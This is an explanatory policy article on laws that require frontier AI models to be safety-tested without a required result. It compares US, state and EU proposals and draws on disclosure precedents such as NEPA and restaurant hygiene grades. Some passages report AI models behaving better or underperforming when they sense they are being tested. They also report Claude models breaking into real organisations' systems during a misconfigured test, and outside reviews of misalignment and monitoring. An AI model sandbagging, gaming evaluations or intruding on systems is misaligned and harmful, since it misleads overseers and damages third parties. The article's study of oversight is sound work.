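# Mandatory safety evaluation of frontier AI models without a required result, and the liberty objections to it

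## What it means to require an evaluation but not a result

A submission-only rule for artificial intelligence is a law that requires the developer of a very capable AI model to have it tested for severe risks before release. The law sets no score the model must reach and gives nobody the power to block the release. Some versions also require the developer to publish an account of the testing.

Suppose the law requires a company to submit a newly trained model to an evaluator, whose staff spend several weeks trying to make the model do harm. They report that it can find and exploit flaws in a corporate network with little human help, and that they got past the safeguards against this within two days. They recommend stronger safeguards. The company publishes the findings with a statement that it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and releases the model unchanged a week later. It has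 broken no law, but it would have if it had released the same model a month earlier, before submitting it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, is the clearest proposal to require an evaluation but not a result. A government office's role would be to test the most capable models and recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments." Congress has not enacted it.

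### Frontier models, evaluations and evaluators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Early policy kept this relative definition. The voluntary safety promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier," as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted. A statute needs a threshold that a company can check in advance, and legislators have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by another Washington think tank, that figure comes from a 2023 presidential order and remains the reference point for most state bills. California's law, SB 53, adds a revenue test and puts its main duties on developers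 with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union sets the threshold for its heavier duties ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office designate smaller models as well.

The compute threshold determines how many models the law covers. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024, he wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security."

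A safety evaluation is structured testing of a model and its safeguards for severe risks. The 2023 order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), named three such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Testers have to find out both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The 2023 order classed a model as risky based on its underlying abilities, even if users would only have access to it with safeguards in place. OpenAI's proposal would have evaluators judge the risk of the system as deployed, safeguards included. A model with dangerous abilities and strong safeguards could therefore be classed as risky under the order but judged acceptable under OpenAI's proposal.

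An evaluation produces evidence about a model but does not by itself determine whether the model passes. Testers may find that a model completed seven of the ten steps in a simulated attack, but someone must still decide whether seven is too many. Under a submission-only rule, the government collects the evidence and leaves that decision to the developer.

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests the developer's models. It may be a private organization or a government office, such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to which OpenAI would give the task. The reason for using an outsider is that companies should not "grade their own homework," a phrase CSIS attributes to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. An evaluator independent of the developer may still answer to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which gives CAISI's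 newer name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, reported in November 2026 that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Readers of an evaluator's findings therefore have reason to care about its independence from both companies and politicians.

### Four kinds of rule

Two questions sort most of the possible rules. Must the developer submit the model? And can the result stop the release?

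Testing is voluntary if the developer does not have to submit the model and the result cannot stop its release. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up this kind of testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. If the developer must submit the model but the result cannot stop its release, the rule is submission-only.

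The answer to both questions is yes for two kinds of rule, which differ in what happens while the authority does nothing. Under a blocking power, a release goes ahead unless an authority forbids, delays or reverses it because of what the evaluation found. Under licensing, release is unlawful until the authority approves it. This matters most when the evaluating office is slow or understaffed, because delay then leaves the public unprotected under a blocking power and keeps the developer from launching under licensing.

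Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go beyond requiring an evaluation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go as far as licensing, and the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, which shows that the government can have the power to block a model without setting a fixed pass mark.

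| Kind of rule | Must the developer submit the model? | Can the result stop the release? | If the authority does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | No | No | Release is lawful | Executive Order 14409 |
| Submission-only rule | Yes | No | Release is lawful once the developer has done its part | OpenAI's blueprint |
| Blocking power | Yes | Yes | Release is lawful | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act |
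| Licensing | Yes | Yes | Release is unlawful | MONITOR Act |

The text of a rule does not always settle which category it falls into. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the June 2026 order expressly withheld authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet six months later, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement in effect formalized what the Trump administration was already doing.

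A submission-only rule can also include a ban on release, which makes it easy to mistake for licensing. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar anyone from deploying a covered model without taking part in a federal testing program, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violators. But the ban would lift as soon as the developer complied, whatever the tests found, and the bill has no penalty for poor results.

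A submission-only rule does not let the government refuse a release because of an evaluation, but it leaves the government's other legal powers in place. CSIS records that in June 2026 the US government used an export control directive, which required no evaluation statute, to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### Participation, disclosure and performance

"Mandatory evaluation" can mean any of three duties, each of which can exist without the others. A law can compel participation, which means handing over the model and cooperating with the testers. It can compel disclosure of what the testers found. Or it can compel performance, which means the model must meet some standard before its public release.

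The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers to participate in testing and very little else. The testing would be classified, the developer would get a formal report on the risks, and Congress would receive the lessons. The bill doesn't require the developer to tell its customers what the report contains. OpenAI's blueprint combines participation with public disclosure, so the developer would publish the evaluation's findings and how it responded to them. Only legislation like the SAFE AI Act, which includes government-set standards, would require a certain level of performance.

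Two laws that require no particular result may still put quite different pressure on a developer. A company that must publish a bad finding has to face its customers, investors and critics. If the finding stays in a classified file, the company faces only officials, who cannot stop it from going ahead under a submission-only rule.

Results can therefore have consequences even when no particular result is required. OpenAI's blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, and a plaintiff would probably cite any published warning that the developer had disregarded. The blueprint would also have federal agencies refuse to run frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized evaluation, though this penalizes a missing evaluation rather than a poor result. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent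 oversight within 360 days of enactment. The plan would be based on the test data and would recommend standards and licensing requirements, so bad results in the first year could influence what results are required in later years.

The difference between a consequence and a prohibition is one of degree, and a heavy enough consequence would amount to a ban. If every federal agency had to drop a supplier after one critical report, few large developers would feel that the decision to release a model was still theirs. The rules proposed so far stay well short of that.

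### From promises to bills, 2023–2025

Developers first agreed to outside testing voluntarily. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) reported that in July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven US companies, including OpenAI, meant to ensure that their AI products were safe before release. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says they committed to internal and external security testing before release, carried out "in part by independent experts." The companies could decide how large that part would be and which experts to use. Some in the industry wanted stronger legal rules. CSIS recalls that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, a stronger rule than the one it proposed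 three years later.

President Biden introduced compulsion on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the largest models to report their training plans, the security of their model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, and that a thief could use to run it), and the results of red-team tests. The companies would do the testing themselves, with no role for outside evaluators, and the order prohibited no result. Until the government issued testing guidance, the duty covered only whatever red-teaming "the company has conducted" on a list of dangers including biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. In the terms above,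 the order compelled disclosure to the government but hardly any participation.

The next year NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, came closer to a submission-only rule. It recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers make the weights widely available, with the results made public as far as possible, but it attached no passing score. The federal effort stopped when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress.

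The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The act obliges developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows in-house evaluation. American states tried to go further but mostly retreated. California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and would have required a means of shutting a model down completely, but Newsom vetoed it. Legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to its successor, SB 53, in July 2025, then removed it before Newsom signed the bill in September. Under SB 53, developers need only disclose whether they used outside reviewers. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar duty to retain an evaluator, which legislators removed after what CSIS calls "fierce opposition," and became law in December. Lawmakers in both states agreed to make companies publish their safety plans,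 but not to make them accept outside checks.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in the same month that SB 53 became law. Their bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. At the end of 2025 the bill had not passed, and no federal law required developers to submit frontier models for testing.

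### Too much coercion, too little effect

Submission-only rules face objections from two sides, one of which is that they coerce too much. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a general version of this complaint in September 2026, when Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation," a remark about burdensome AI regulation in general rather than any particular bill. The complaint is stronger when applied to submission-only rules, because the state would be ordering a company that has harmed nobody to hand over its most valuable secrets for inspection and hold back a product while officials study it, even though the rule lets the company ignore what they conclude.

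The other complaint is that such rules achieve too little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that same month with allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, arguing that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding federal standards. The signatories were writing about voluntary transparency, and they wanted compulsory independent evaluation, but they objected to letting companies set the rules that evaluation is supposed to serve. On that view, the rule failed in the opening example even though the company obeyed it, because the company published its critical report and released the model unchanged.

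The complaint that the rule burdens developers supports a lighter rule, and the complaint that it is too weak supports a power to block releases, but they could both be correct. If findings seldom change what developers do, even a small burden achieves very little and is harder to justify. A defender of the rule has to show that the information is worth compelling even though nobody can use it to forbid a release.

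Submission-only rules can be compared to compulsory voting, which requires citizens to turn out on election day but, because the ballot is secret, leaves them free to choose any candidate or none. If a state may require that, a defender of submission-only rules can ask why it may not also require developers to submit their models for evaluation without requiring a particular result.

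## What developers must submit, when, and to whom

A developer under a submission-only rule has more to work out than a citizen under a compulsory voting law, who only has to turn up at a polling place. The developer needs to know whether the rule covers its model, when and to whom it must submit the model, how much the testers may see, and how long they may take. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint settles some of these points and leaves the numbers to Congress. Four legal texts supply numbers, and the choices in them largely determine how demanding such a duty would be.

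The federal bill most similar to the blueprint is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, which has been before the U.S. Congress since September 2025. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, relies on licensed private evaluators instead of a government office. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, but the July text is more useful for comparison because it describes an evaluation system in detail. The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four already in force.

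The remaining text comes from Massachusetts, where the state Senate voted in July 2026 to make large developers hire outside evaluators. The wording is in an amendment by Senator Rush to a long economic development bill (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026). *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill, which passed 148 to 2, has no AI provisions, and that a conference committee has been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. The committee had not finished by December 3, and the bill will lapse unless the two chambers agree by January 5, 2027. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with other large companies about the proposal. Even if the proposal passes, it may not last, because OpenAI's blueprint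 would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework exists.

### Which models, and at what moment

OpenAI would limit the duty to "the most capable frontier models" but proposes no numerical threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies its threshold of 10^26 operations to companies of any size. It also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold as a developer, so a small firm that retrained a very large open model could have the same duty as the laboratory that built it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect.

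Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act both start from the same threshold of 10^26 operations and add tests of company size. The underlying bill in the Massachusetts Legislature counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act requires independent assessments only of developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company that had spent $12 billion and taken in $3 billion over that period would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own safety plan. These tests spare small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute.

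The rules also differ on when the duty arises. Under OpenAI's proposal, public release triggers it. Because developers update their models constantly, OpenAI would also have Congress set thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. Thresholds that were too low would leave evaluators with more minor updates than they could handle, while thresholds that were too high would let a developer have a modest version tested and then improve it without another evaluation.

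The ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies to deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a model internally without triggering the ban. Its duty to cooperate begins earlier, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it has taken steps to start a training run. Officials could in principle request training data and design details before the model is finished.

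The Massachusetts proposal and the FRONTIER Act both require evaluations at regular intervals. A large developer in Massachusetts would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each of its own risk reports, and have an evaluation done at least every 120 days. The FRONTIER Act requires an assessment report at least every six months. Under both, a company could release a new model the day after one report and face no scheduled outside evaluation of it for months. The FRONTIER Act narrows that gap by requiring the evaluator to file a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favorable finding, and by allowing the Commerce Department to order an extra assessment at any time.

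Evaluations on a fixed schedule do cover internal use. AI companies use their strongest models in their own research for some time before they sell them, and sometimes never sell them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A rule that applies only on release would miss these risks. OpenAI concedes this and proposes a second duty alongside its pre-release evaluation. Private organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess highly capable internal deployments and how much AI is speeding up AI development.

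### How much the testers can see

Testers can have several levels of access to a model, and each lets them find out different things. With ordinary interface access, they type requests and read the replies, as a customer would. This shows them how the product behaves, but if the model refuses to help with a weapon, they can't tell whether it could have helped.

A version with the safeguards removed resolves that ambiguity by showing what the model can do without them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), cybersecurity evaluations normally use models without safeguards. OpenAI proposes assessing the deployed system's capabilities, safeguards and resulting risk, and testers need both versions to do that.

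Sharing the model's weights gives testers deeper access, because they can then retrain the model and examine its internal workings. This lets them estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or what anyone could do if the developer published the weights. But the weights could then be stolen from a second organization as well. Internal documents, such as training records, incident logs and the developer's own test results, can show whether the version under test is the one going on sale, and what the company already knows about it.

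OpenAI does not specify which of these CAISI would get, but it wants CAISI to have classified computing facilities for evaluations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires the most disclosure. On request, the developer must give the Secretary of Energy the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its architecture and training. The depth of each evaluation would therefore depend on what the Secretary requested.

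In Massachusetts, evaluators would get all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published reports and its most capable frontier models. They could also question the company and would be entitled to reasonable answers. The developer could forbid them to copy documents or take notes, and could require them to work on its premises. The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators a similar right to records, systems and staff, and requires them to describe any material limit on their access in their report. This disclosure is useful because it lets readers tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request access through an interface or by further technical means, including source code.

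Developers and testers might disagree about what access is "reasonably necessary." A developer might argue, for example, that testers can measure hacking ability without the weights. The FRONTIER Act allows fines for withholding access, which gives the evaluator some leverage. The penalty clause in the Massachusetts bill does not mention access.

### Who tests, and how long they have

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test the models, but the testing requirement would take effect only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity." To reach that point, CAISI would need permanent legal status, money, faster hiring and help from the security agencies. The blueprint does not name anyone to decide when CAISI is ready, and a statute that copied it could delay the requirement for years.

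Once the duty was in effect, CAISI would have to finish each evaluation within a period fixed by statute. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff, hardware or bandwidth, or because of "other constraints," the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from a slow agency, a real danger when a model may stay at the frontier for only a few months. But Congress could also make the duty ineffective, without repealing it, by underfunding CAISI.

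The words "other constraints" are also a problem because the developer controls some causes of delay. If the statute allowed 30 days, and the company opened the interface on the first day but supplied the version without safeguards on the twenty-fifth, CAISI would miss its deadline and the company could go ahead. A well-drafted statute would start the 30 days only when CAISI confirmed that it had what it needed, and would pause them while requests were outstanding.

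The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up its testing program but sets no deadline for finishing any particular test. It also doesn't define "participate." A company might argue that it had participated once it enrolled and answered every request, even if testing had hardly begun. The department might reply that participation lasts until the tests are over, in which case a slow evaluation could delay a release indefinitely. The bill would then work much like licensing, although its text includes no power to refuse a release.

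Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. After receiving each report, the developer has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it will do about the recommendations, and the evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department a summary that includes the opinion, and must publish a redacted copy of the report. These requirements would not begin until a year after the department licenses the first evaluator with room to take on work.

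The AI Act lets developers do the basic evaluation in-house but requires them to use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has received is not enough, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission decides whether to carry out such an evaluation, so many models may never undergo one.

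In both American schemes, the company under evaluation usually pays the private evaluator. Massachusetts would forbid the evaluator from having any financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But if no public or pooled money is available, the developer could pay the evaluator at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The evaluator would also have to certify its independence to the state attorney general and list its funding sources and its other recent work for the company.

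These rules address crude forms of pressure but do less about an evaluator's interest in being hired again. With evaluations due about three times a year, a developer that disliked a severe report could hire somebody else four months later, and every evaluator would know it. Under the Massachusetts amendment, the attorney general could address this by arranging pooled funding and by rating evaluators on rigor and on their record of finding real problems. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing. An evaluator can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had identified the failing and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives evaluators a commercial reason to report bad news. But the bill also gives licensed evaluators almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the risk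 of losing the license has to provide nearly all of that incentive.

Government testers avoid the problem of payment, but they may face political pressure and have to compete with developers for staff. Private evaluators would face the same staff shortage if several mandates took effect at the same time. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently expected these problems, since the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether there are enough evaluators and how independent they are.

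### Penalties for refusing, and the effect of a bad result

OpenAI calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies fail to meet their obligations, but proposes no specific fine. Of the two federal bills, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, while the FRONTIER Act makes that amount the maximum. The FRONTIER Act's assessments apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $9 million a day. Such a company might treat even the maximum fine as a tolerable business expense. The Attorney General could also seek a court order enforcing compliance, which is probably the stronger threat.

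A more basic weakness of the Massachusetts bill is that it does not list failing to hire an evaluator as a violation, and Rush's amendment does not change that. The listed violations are failing to publish or transmit a required document, making false statements, failing to report incidents and departing from one's own safety framework. They carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the attorney general may pursue. The attorney general might argue that a company with no evaluation had failed to publish a required link to the report, but a duty this central should not depend on that argument. The conference committee could fix the problem by adding one sentence to the bill.

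The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for denying the Commission access to a model for evaluation. This is the only one of these penalties that rises with the company's turnover.

Under the blueprint, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Massachusetts amendment, a developer that submits to evaluation would keep its right to release the model even if the report is damning. The FRONTIER Act is nearly the same in ordinary cases. The developer must respond to recommended corrections, but declining to make them is not on the Act's list of punishable violations. If there is an imminent catastrophic risk, however, the evaluator must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model. In the EU, a bad result can have legal effect without an emergency, because providers have a standing duty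 to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

| Rule | Who evaluates | When | Penalty for refusing | Legal effect of a bad result on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before public release | No amount proposed | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before deployment | At least $1 million a day | None |
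| Massachusetts amendment | Third party hired by the developer | At least every 120 days | No express penalty for failing to hire an evaluator | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private body hired by the developer | At least every six months | Up to $1 million a day | None, unless the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission if it chooses | Continuing duty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission may restrict, withdraw or recall |

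### Complying while revealing little

A company could satisfy most of these rules and still leave its evaluators with little idea of the risk. The simplest way is to submit a model that differs from the one customers will use. This can happen without fraud, because developers keep training a model during the evaluation and later connect it to tools, such as web browsers and code editors, that let it do more. Massachusetts addresses part of this problem by giving evaluators the developer's most capable models. The FRONTIER Act counts a new feature, a new way of retraining the model or a release of its weights as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A submission-only statute would need a similar provision and a way for evaluators to confirm afterwards that the model on sale matches the one they tested.

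Too little testing time does the same damage less visibly. Failing to find a way past a safeguard proves little unless the search was long and skilled. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of discovering a particular flaw on each day of work. The chance that it has missed the flaw after n days is 0.95^n, which is 77% after five days, 36% after twenty and about 5% after sixty. Real testing is less regular, since teams learn as they go and cannot find some flaws at all. Still, a clean report after two months is much stronger evidence than one after a week, even though a press release could describe both the same way.

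Even if the developer cooperates fully and the evaluators do everything asked of them, the findings may be wrong. A model may pick up signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in use or perform below its real ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of the company's own safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models' covert capabilities stronger, than the company believes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does at least include deceiving human operators among the dangers to test for, and would have the Energy Department arrange blind evaluations where feasible.

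Evaluators also make mistakes. Anthropic's assessment of its cybersecurity incidents describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests that a single outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Because the safeguards were off, as they usually are in such tests, the evaluation itself caused harm. A law that requires more such testing should also set security standards for the testers, which the blueprint discusses much less than security for developers' weights.

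### What outside evaluation has established so far

The same incidents give some reason to think that handing over records is worthwhile. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. While gathering material to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included the fourth break-in. It then widened its search to some 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic acted voluntarily, so this does not test the effect of a legal duty, but it suggests that preparing for an outsider's inspection can reveal things an internal review missed, even before the outsider reaches any conclusions.

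METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show more directly how much outside reviewers can establish. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning goals or behavior at odds with what their developers intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

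For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the result as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. Still, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving evaluators unredacted documents, as Massachusetts and the FRONTIER Act would.

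A deeper review followed in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The two reviews covered different subjects, so we can't simply attribute the disagreement to better access. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to METR's findings. A statute could easily copy this arrangement, which would protect secrets without letting a company quietly remove the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion.

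Both reviews found low risk, but neither guarantees much about the next model. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, the finding does not carry over to a successor capable enough to be dangerous. Evaluators can also establish that a model has a dangerous ability, or that a safeguard fails, with far more confidence than they can establish that a model is safe. Under a submission-only rule, the threshold for re-evaluation is therefore one of the most important numbers in the statute, and it is one of those OpenAI left blank.

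## How findings affect a release that no one can forbid

Under a submission-only rule, a damning report does not stop a release, so it matters only if someone acts on it. The developer might fix what the testers found. Customers, investors or employees might react once the report is public. If the model later causes harm, a court might hold the developer liable for ignoring a danger it knew about. Government agencies might refuse to buy the model, and legislators might use the findings to write a stricter law.

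Direct evidence from AI is scarce, because these rules are still proposals. But governments have often forced people to produce information while leaving them free to act on it or not, and researchers have measured some of the results. The most useful precedents are environmental impact statements, the US inventory of toxic emissions, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles and published death rates for heart surgery.

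### Fixing what the testers found

Developers fix some problems simply because somebody points them out. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, working under a voluntary arrangement, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. A skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

The repair did not require anyone to publish anything. Publishing the details beforehand would have helped attackers, which is a good reason to let a developer see a report some time before the public does. The repair did depend on a specific finding and a cheap remedy. A finding that the model itself is skilled at hacking is much harder to act on, because the developer has already paid to train the model and removing the ability would probably make it worse at programming too. The company is more likely to add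 filters or restrict who can use the model.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to improve decisions by making people study the consequences first. Before a federal agency carries out or permits a project with significant environmental effects, it must publish an environmental impact statement, but the act does not dictate the decision. The Supreme Court made this clear in 1989, in a case about a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. According to Chen's summary of the case, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the Forest Service studied the resort's effects on wildlife and possible ways to reduce them. Its impact statement recommended a permit for a 16-lift ski area.

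A lower court held that the Forest Service also needed a worst-case analysis and a complete plan for limiting the damage. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices wrote, in the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that the Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire local mule deer herd. According to LexPlug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the National Environmental Policy Act aims to prevent "uninformed, rather than unwise, agency action." A submission-only rule applies the same principle to AI developers.

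In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court made the duty easier to satisfy. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, for which the agency had written a statement of about 3,600 pages. The justices held that the agency did not have to study the drilling and refining that the line might encourage, because those were separate projects. They also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how far such a study should go. If an AI statute left the scope of an evaluation equally open, evaluators might similarly ignore what other companies could build on the model.

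Nobody can observe what an agency would have approved without an impact statement, so it is hard to say how often the statements have changed projects. It is easier to see that agencies often avoid writing a full statement by committing to enough mitigation to keep the expected damage below the level that counts as significant. AI developers might respond to a threshold in the same way. If the law required a new evaluation only when the deployed system passed some level of risk, a developer might strengthen its safeguards to stay below that level, which would be a gain. If the threshold were instead 10^26 operations of training compute, the developer might stop training just short of it, and it is not clear that this would make anybody safer.

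NEPA also lets opponents of a project sue over an inadequate environmental impact statement, which can delay the project, sometimes for years. OpenAI's blueprint proposes no right for outsiders to challenge a superficial evaluation or an evasive response to it.

### Customers

Publishing results lets customers punish a bad one, and restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known example. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In January 1998 it began issuing letter-grade cards, and by the end of the year cities with about 80% of the county's restaurants required owners to display them.

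Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the effect of the grade cards using inspection scores, revenue figures from tax records and hospital admissions. Their main sample covered 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The drop in admissions is the most important result, because more generous grading by inspectors could explain the higher scores but not the drop in admissions.

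The illness result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader expanded the hospital data from five years to 26 and added legally required illness reports from doctors and laboratories. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, mostly due to contaminated eggs, had struck the south of the state just before grading began. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across Southern California, including Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

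| Year | Los Angeles, salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, salmonella cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 40% in Orange County. Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grading that year. The estimated drop in hospital admissions there was about a quarter, almost the same as in Los Angeles.

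Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by a decline relative to central and northern California but agreed that it was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties. That is possible, but it can't explain why rates in those counties were already falling in 1996. Ho and colleagues report that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects, so they did not show that grading has no effect on health. They also did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. There is decent evidence that diners noticed the grades and restaurants earned better ones, but no reliable evidence that fewer people fell ill.

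The form of a disclosure also affects how people respond to it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with Yelp and the City of San Francisco, reports that posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the rest. An alert that appeared only for the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. A long technical report on an AI model, with the details of its most dangerous abilities redacted, is much less likely to change what customers do than a warning they see when they are about to buy.

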